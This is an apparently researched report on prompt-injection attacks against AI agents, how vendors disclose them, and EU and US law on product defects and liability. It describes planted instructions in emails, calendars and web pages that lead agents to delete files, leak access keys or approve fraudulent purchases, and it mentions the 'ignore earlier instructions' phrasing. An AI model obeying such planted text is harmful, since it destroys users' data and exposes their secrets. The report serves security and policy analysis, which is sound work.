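Other catalogues blur the distinction between possible and actual harm. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* is an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. It classifies LayerX's calendar attack as an incident that has "directly led to harm" because attackers could infect users' computers. LayerX had shown that the attack was possible, which looks more like a hazard under the OECD's categories. Counting such entries as cases of actual harm will overstate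 the damage.

Google researchers looked for planted instructions on the open web using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They first searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. This turned up many articles about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place in its page, and then people checked the results.

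Much of what remained did not attack the reader. Some site owners played pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others told assistants what to include in a summary, tried to get their business recommended, or tried to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. The researchers found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. They thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and they saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

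Between November 2025 and February 2026 the malicious category grew by 32%. Google didn't publish the page counts, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The scan also left out most social media and could miss unusual wording. More important for Nora, whose attacker used email, it covered only web pages and not email, calendar entries or private documents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which also covers a report from the same week by the security firm Forcepoint, describes traps for agents slowly spreading across the web. Google concluded more modestly that attackers are experimenting, though it expects attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated soon.

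No public account links a loss to the missing notices about Guan's three attacks, and a threat tracker's entry on the SecurityWeek report lists no known exploitation. But The Next Web writes of agent vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" and describes an agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent purchase orders after attackers convinced it that its spending limit was $500,000 instead of $10,000. The article names no company in that case and does not suggest that an advisory would have prevented the fraud.

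A stolen key is harder to notice than a crash caused by a faulty brake, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was harmed. A developer whose key was stolen in November sees a slightly larger bill in February and has no log to compare it with. Nobody has shown how many users have been harmed because they weren't told, so the argument for telling them has to rest mainly on what they can't do without a notice.

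### Flowise, where the vendor did publish

Flowise, the AI agent builder whose command filter OX Security bypassed, had an earlier, separate flaw, CVE-2025-59528. When a user entered settings for connecting to an MCP server, Flowise ran part of the text as code, so an attacker could take over the server running Flowise. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

Flowise's vendor did nearly everything that the three companies in Guan's case did not. It fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6 and credited the researcher. GitHub's advisory, *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), appeared on 15 September. A week later the flaw was in the public catalogue, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) lists the fixed version. Anyone using a vulnerability scanner could have learned about the flaw by the end of that month.

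In April 2026 the security firm VulnCheck saw attackers trying to use the flaw. VulnCheck vice president Caitlin Condon said that defenders had had more than six months to patch and that more than 12,000 Flowise servers were exposed to the internet (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw was the third in Flowise that attackers had exploited.

VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 servers that anyone could reach, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that it is unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version. An attacker also needs an API token, a kind of password for programs, according to Flowise's advisory. VulnCheck detected the attacks on its own monitoring network, and Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that they came from a single internet address. The evidence therefore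 shows attempted attacks and many possible targets, but it doesn't show that thousands of companies were hacked or even that thousands were unpatched.

Attackers would have little reason to target a flaw that everyone had fixed, so some owners of Flowise servers presumably never saw the advisory, or saw it and put off the update. Vendors who doubt the value of another advisory can fairly cite this case as evidence that publishing a notice doesn't make people act on it.

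The case doesn't support silence, though. A Flowise owner who read the news in April could check one version number and know within a minute whether to worry, while a project owner who read Guan's post that month had no list of affected versions to check. VulnCheck's network also detected no immediate wave of attacks after the advisory, which is some comfort to a vendor that fears helping attackers. The people whose data passed through a Flowise server were no better off than Nora's clients, since they couldn't use a CVE record without knowing what software a company uses.

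### Where a flaw without a patch can go

For a weakness that remains after every update, vendors and researchers have places other than an advisory to put what they know.

| Channel | What it records | Who receives it | What an ordinary user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-issue list | Types of attack the vendor has acknowledged | Mainly bug hunters | A public page, if she looks for it |
| System card | Test results for a model | Customers, researchers, journalists | A long technical document |
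| FLARE-AI | One reported flaw, in a standard format | Whoever the reporter selects | Nothing, unless a recipient publishes it |
| Agent Incident Registry | Events that are already public | Mainly people who design safety tests | A searchable catalogue, but no alerts |

Google's page for Antigravity is the clearest example of a known-issue list. For a developer deciding whether to leave automatic execution on, the page is better than no disclosure. But its entries don't give an attack's success rate or explain how to check for past theft, and users have to find the page themselves. A list also helps users only if it is public, and GitHub had published no advisory when it called Guan's finding a known issue.

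System cards, the reports that AI laboratories publish with new models, contain far more testing and can even predict a particular failure. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, an article on Guan's attacks, says in its headline that one vendor's system card had predicted the leak. If so, the vendor had publicly disclosed the weakness in general terms, but owners of the affected tool still had no reason to replace their keys. A system card describes a model, while the leak depended on which tools and secrets the model had access to in a product. Nora would have to know which model her assistant uses, find the right document, and work out what a success rate against a test set means for her mailbox.

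### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026, is a form for reporting flaws in any company's AI system. It accepts almost any report, including dangers that have not yet hurt anyone and failures without an attacker, so a reporter doesn't first have to argue about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. The form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the later questions depend on the answers. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. If a report involves abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting it, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

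FLARE-AI's main novelty is that it turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and lets the reporter send it to any of dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases at once. This suits a weakness that many models share. At present a researcher who finds one attack that works on five companies' agents has to complete five forms, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to their competitors. Of the 12 existing systems they compared, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three let reporters stay anonymous.

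Longpre and colleagues developed the form with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In some sessions, security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers had trouble with ambiguous terms and questions that had no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both problems. This is decent evidence that specialists can use the form. No one has yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and the team leaves that for future work.

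FLARE-AI affects users who haven't been told of a flaw only indirectly. It keeps no central store of reports, which gives reporters control and avoids creating a target for thieves, but leaves Nora with nothing to search. She could use the form herself if her assistant did something alarming, but she would learn of somebody else's report only if one of its recipients published it. The vendor can stay silent about a report made through FLARE-AI, as it can about any other.

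### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the registry from sources such as security advisories, researchers' blogs, court records and the press. They collected 602 candidates up to 5 September 2026 and merged the duplicates, which left the 487 records. Each record has a permanent identifier, a link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Where the sources allow, it also covers how the attack got in, what the agent could do, and whether a safeguard failed. An event can be included even if the vendor doesn't agree that the flaw is a defect, so the registry can hold cases that would never get a CVE record.

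A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. The check could therefore catch slips, but it couldn't show that two people would independently classify an event the same way. The quotations prove only that a source made a claim, and Kumar and colleagues did not try to reproduce the attacks. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. They plan a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

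The contents also depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 first appeared on Rehberger's blog, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. For 390 of all 487 records, the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed, which is probably what a user deciding whether to trust a similar product would most want to know.

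The registry is most useful to people who test agents. The 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a common benchmark, are all attacks through planted text, while the registry has 92 failures with no attacker. A vendor that tests only against attacks would miss failures like the one that deleted the Replit user's database, and a report of one would not qualify for a bug bounty limited to attacks.

Nora can search the registry for her assistant by name. If she finds nothing, she can't conclude much, because the registry has no public source to quote when a researcher reports a flaw privately and the vendor fixes it without announcing it.

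## What the law says about defects, warnings and disclosure

When a vendor declines a report or fixes a flaw quietly, it applies its own definitions, which don't bind courts or regulators. In Europe, one new law sets security duties for software makers and another lets people claim compensation for defective products. The United States has no general equivalent of the security law and leaves compensation mostly to state law, which judges developed in cases about cars, tyres and machinery.

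Suppose Nora also has the assistant on her home computer. When she installed it, a notice warned her that AI agents make mistakes and may act on harmful content, and she clicked "continue". Months later, instructions planted in an email make the assistant delete the only copy of her family photographs.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition has no exception for behaviour the vendor intended, weaknesses every competitor shares, or risks the user agreed to. An assistant's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails is fairly clearly a susceptibility, even if engineers wouldn't call it a bug.

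The duty to ship a secure product means that it must reach the market with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, a narrower term that covers only those an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Read literally, this rule would ban every AI agent, since all vendors know that prompt injection sometimes works.

The literal reading is probably wrong, because the requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's risk assessment. The general standard is a level of security appropriate to the risks. A vendor could argue that an attack isn't effectively usable if it almost always fails and the agent can do little harm. Nora's vendor would struggle to argue this about an assistant that can delete anything on her computer. No court has decided what counts as effectively usable.

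Some of the other requirements fit agents better. Products must have secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can reach them, and protect data, commands and configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised. The last requirement covers Nora's photographs and the settings files that planted text rewrote in the attacks on Kiro and Windsurf. Products must also record relevant activity, such as access to data, which would help users find out whether an attack had worked.

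None of these requirements applies yet. The European Commission confirmed in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) that the main duties start on 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then is exempt until its maker modifies it substantially. The security firm SCHUTZWERK explains in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) that whether a change is substantial depends on its effect, not its size, so a small feature that opens a new interface can count. Vendors add features to agents so often that few products are likely to stay exempt for long. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

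### Installed and hosted agents

The Act covers products but generally not services. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that for software to be covered, users must receive it and be able to run it on their side, and that software running remotely is usually outside the Act. Claude Desktop and Google's Antigravity are therefore the kind of product it covers, but an agent that Nora opens only in her browser probably isn't.

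Under the Act, remote processing counts as part of a product if the maker developed the software, or had it developed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. A vendor therefore can't avoid the Act just by moving an installed agent's work to its own servers. Nora's assistant is a program on her computer that sends text to a language model. If her vendor built the model, it is very likely part of the product.

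Many vendors instead rent the model from an AI laboratory. The model then probably counts as an outside component, like the third-party storage service in SCHUTZWERK's example. The vendor must still take care that the component doesn't compromise the product's security, so the vendor couldn't answer a vulnerability report simply by blaming the laboratory.

For purely hosted agents, another EU law, the NIS2 directive, sets security duties for medium-sized and large cloud providers. It regulates how providers manage risks to their services, but doesn't have the same rules against shipping products with known flaws. So the same agent can come under different laws depending on whether the user installs it or opens it in a browser.

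Free software can be a product too. Orrick notes that open-source software counts as on the market if its maker uses it to earn money from other products. The GitHub tools that Guan attacked may well meet this test, since they are free but create demand for their makers' paid models. A foundation that only supports an open-source project has lighter duties and can't be fined under the Act.

A company that finds a vulnerability in shared code must report it to the maintainers and fix it in its own product. In the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, this means that even if OX Security is right that Anthropic should have designed the kit differently, each maker of a product in scope will have to deal with the consequences for its own users.

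### Whether "outside our threat model" is an answer

The Act allows makers to use a threat model. A maker must assess risks in light of the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use and conditions of use. The maker can therefore give little weight to attackers who could not realistically reach the product. SCHUTZWERK accepts that a protected environment can be part of the intended purpose if the protection is real and documented.

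Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, as Orrick summarises it, makers must measure any remaining risk against a regulatory threshold, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a manual that tells customers to operate a control system only in trusted networks doesn't replace a login on the control interface.

Anthropic's statement that Security Review is suitable only for trusted pull requests resembles that instruction. It would help Anthropic if owners used the tool only that way. But if owners can be expected to run it on strangers' code, the assessment must still include that risk.

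LayerX's calendar attack is harder to judge, because the user had chosen to run tools without approval prompts and the Act lets makers consider how people configure a product. But reading a calendar is a normal use of an assistant, and outsiders can put entries in many calendars. Anthropic would have to explain why the remaining risk was appropriate for that use, and calling the attack "outside our threat model" would not be enough.

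The guidance also accepts that makers can't eliminate all risk, which supports vendors who say that no model will ever resist every prompt injection. But if the available measures don't reduce a risk enough, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A vendor that can't stop its model from following instructions injected by strangers may therefore have to prevent it from deleting files after it has read their emails.

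Nora's warning can't replace such a change. The Act requires makers both to provide a secure product and to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant security risks. In SCHUTZWERK's reading, a vague disclaimer that passes an unresolved design problem to the customer doesn't work. This reading isn't binding. The Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The court has not ruled on an AI agent.

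### Duties to tell authorities and users

One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products that were already on the market. A maker must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident, to a national response team and to ENISA. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out three steps:

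1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. A final report, due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the second notification for an incident.

The maker must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them about any steps they need to take. If it does not do so in time, the authorities may inform users instead. For installed agents, this is the notice that Nora and the developers in the GitHub example would have needed.

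However, the duty for vulnerabilities starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity office says a published exploit isn't enough if nobody has seen it used in an attack, so neither Guan's post nor LayerX's demonstration would have triggered the duty. Responsibly disclosed flaws rarely have a known victim, so this rule probably wouldn't cover most of the cases that vendors and researchers argue about.

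A vendor must send the early warning within 24 hours of assessing a suspicious signal and becoming reasonably certain that an attack took place. If Nora complains, the 24 hours start when her vendor confirms that a planted email caused the deletion of her photographs. A vendor that keeps poor records may never become certain, although SCHUTZWERK notes that vendors must assess such signals without delay.

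From December 2027, makers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The notice must describe the flaw, the affected product, the impact, the severity and the remedy. Makers may delay the notice in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the fix. The law would make most silent fixes unlawful for the products it covers, though it doesn't require a CVE record.

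A change such as the one Anthropic made to Security Review would probably require a notice under these rules. But a vendor that declines a report and changes nothing has issued no security update, so it has no duty to publish a notice. It must still remedy vulnerabilities without delay, but users may hear nothing unless a regulator rejects the vendor's view that there was nothing to remedy. Vendors will also have to provide a contact point for reports and a disclosure policy, which would help researchers who find flaws in products whose vendors have no reporting channel today.

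The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers stolen personal data, whether the agent is installed or hosted. If a vendor was handling the firm's files for Nora when the attacker stole them, it would have to tell her once it knew about the theft. She would generally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and would have to tell her clients if the theft put them at high risk. These duties follow a breach and don't require anyone to announce a flaw.

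Every US state requires companies to tell people when someone steals certain kinds of personal information, and listed companies must tell investors about material cyber incidents. But no general federal law requires a vendor to announce a flaw it has fixed.

### Compensation for the photographs in Europe

Nora would seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't provide it. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

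The new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. A hosted agent can therefore be a defective product under the directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its instructions, its foreseeable use and the security rules that apply to it. The directive's introductory text adds that warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may consider the notice Nora clicked through, but it can't decide the case on that alone.

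Nora's vendor could argue that by late 2026 everyone knows agents make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect a perfectly reliable one. That argument is fair for a badly worded email or a wrong date, but much weaker when a stranger can erase a family's photographs, because people may be entitled to more safety than experience has taught them to expect. No court has decided how safe an agent has to be.

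Several other rules favour Nora:

| Vendor's argument | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| A criminal caused the loss | A third party's act doesn't reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective |
| The flaw appeared after the sale | No defence if the maker controlled the software and failed to supply a necessary security update |
| Nobody can fully fix prompt injection | The scientific defence concerns defects that nobody could have discovered |
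| The licence excludes liability | A contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person |

The third rule matters for the argument about flaws that can't be fully fixed. Vendors have known about prompt injection for years, so they can't say that it was scientifically impossible to discover, even if it can't yet be removed. Some member states may also exclude this defence for certain kinds of product.

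Nora still has to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the deletion. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It must also presume one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Cyber Resilience Act may supply such requirements, but its main duties take effect a year after the directive does. If Nora had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the attack, the court could reduce her compensation.

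The directive covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, including the cost of recovering it, so it covers the photographs. Whether she gets anything for their sentimental value depends on national law. If she could restore them for free from a backup, she might have no loss to claim. If the assistant had sent them to a stranger instead, she would have no claim under this directive for the loss of privacy, but she might have one under data protection law.

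### Design defects and warnings in American law

No American court appears to have decided whether a vendor is liable when an attacker hijacks its agent with planted text. Lawyers would have to argue from older rules, many of them summarised in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, published in 1998. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, and states follow it to different degrees.

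Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Nora could propose an assistant that asks before it deletes files, or one that can't delete anything after reading outside mail. The vendor could reply that these limits make the assistant less useful, and a court would take that loss into account. Engineers have much the same argument about which routes to leave open, but in a lawsuit a jury may have to decide it.

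Under the Restatement, a warning also doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez in 1998. A mechanic put a tyre on a wheel of the wrong size, despite a clear warning on the tyre, and was injured when it exploded. He still won, because the maker could have used a safer design that competitors had adopted.

An older rule, from the second Restatement (1965), is better for vendors. It lets a seller assume that users will read and follow a warning, and treats the product as not defective if it is safe when they follow it. Some courts still give this rule weight. The rule fits a label about wheel sizes better than it fits Nora's notice, which warned her about harmful content but gave her no instruction that would have made the assistant safe.

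Nora could bring a separate claim for failure to warn, arguing that the notice didn't tell her a stranger's email might cause the agent to delete her files. The vendor might reply that the danger was obvious or widely known, but this would be hard to argue when the user is an ordinary consumer. She would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what she did, and people's habit of clicking through prompts could count against her.

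A vendor can also argue that the user assumed the risk. Traditionally, this defence requires that the user knew of the particular danger and faced it voluntarily and unreasonably. Clicking "continue" on a general notice is weak evidence of that. Many states no longer treat assumption of risk as a complete defence in such cases and instead reduce the award by the user's share of fault.

### Obstacles to an American claim

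Before a court compares designs, it may have to decide whether the assistant is a product, because product liability traditionally applied to physical objects. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot. The claims could proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling about a chatbot and a personal injury, so it is of limited help to Nora.

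She would then have to show that deleted photographs are damaged property. If a court treats them only as lost information, the economic loss rule may bar her claim. Under this rule, purely financial losses are generally a matter for contract law, not product liability law. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to personal files.

The contract is usually the software licence, which vendors write to limit their liability. American courts often enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them and agreed. The 1998 Restatement rejects disclaimers in personal injury claims, but it doesn't give the same protection to property. An American court might therefore enforce a cap on damages that would be invalid against Nora's claim under the European directive.

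Many consumer licences also require arbitration and forbid class actions. Nora would then have to bring a small individual claim before a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent. This may be one reason courts have said so little about agents, and it could keep the main questions undecided for years.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Nora's vendor could still dispute that its design caused the loss, or argue that she was partly at fault.

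The Federal Trade Commission can act even if Nora doesn't sue. It can challenge a practice as unfair if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Its 2017 case against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, shows that this can be harder when a flaw has been demonstrated but no one is known to have been harmed. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the agency had not identified consumers who had suffered harm. Other claims continued, and D-Link agreed in 2019 to a security programme. In Nora's case, the agency could cite her deleted photographs as harm.

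The disputes over agents that have reached court so far don't necessarily help users. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. That case is about whether the agent may enter Amazon's site on a customer's behalf, not who pays when a stranger takes control of the agent.

### The same attack on a company

Now suppose a company installed the assistant after the same warning, and the planted email made the assistant send the company's access keys to an attacker, who ran up a large bill. The software, the attack and the vendor's mistake are the same, but the company is far less likely to get compensation.

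| Law | Nora's deleted photographs | The company's stolen keys | Not yet decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor must report the attack and tell users | Same | When susceptibility to injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability" |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation if the agent was defective | No claim | How safe an agent must be |
| US product liability | Possible claim for defective design | Economic loss rule probably bars it | Whether an agent is a product and files are property |
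| Licence under US law | May limit damages and require arbitration | Probably limits damages | How far general AI warnings affect a claim |

The Cyber Resilience Act protects businesses as well as consumers, so a vendor's duties are nearly the same for both. The main difference is that a vendor and a business customer may agree on less secure default settings for a product made specially for that customer. An ordinary subscription to a standard assistant wouldn't qualify for this exception.

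Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and it doesn't cover stolen keys or lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. The European ban on excluding liability by contract doesn't prevent such terms, because it protects only claims under the directive.

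The company would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about negligence. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have led to renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring the directive back.

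In the United States, the economic loss rule is a more serious obstacle for the company than for Nora. The Supreme Court gave the main reason in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval, a 1986 case about ship turbines. It reasoned that businesses can bargain over who pays when a product fails, and can insure themselves, so courts should generally hold them to their contracts. A company that buys an agent can at least read the licence and ask for better terms, although a small firm has little chance of changing a large vendor's standard contract.

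The rule has exceptions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed Delta's computers and led to thousands of cancelled flights. The ruling suggests that a licence may not protect an extremely careless vendor, for instance one that knew strangers could obtain customers' keys and did nothing. But Delta's case concerns the vendor's own update, so it doesn't establish that a vendor is liable when an outsider plants instructions.

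The keys might also give access to data belonging to the company's customers. The licence generally doesn't take away those customers' rights, because they aren't parties to it. They would still need a law that covers their kind of loss, and if they had lost only money, they probably couldn't recover anything under American product liability law.
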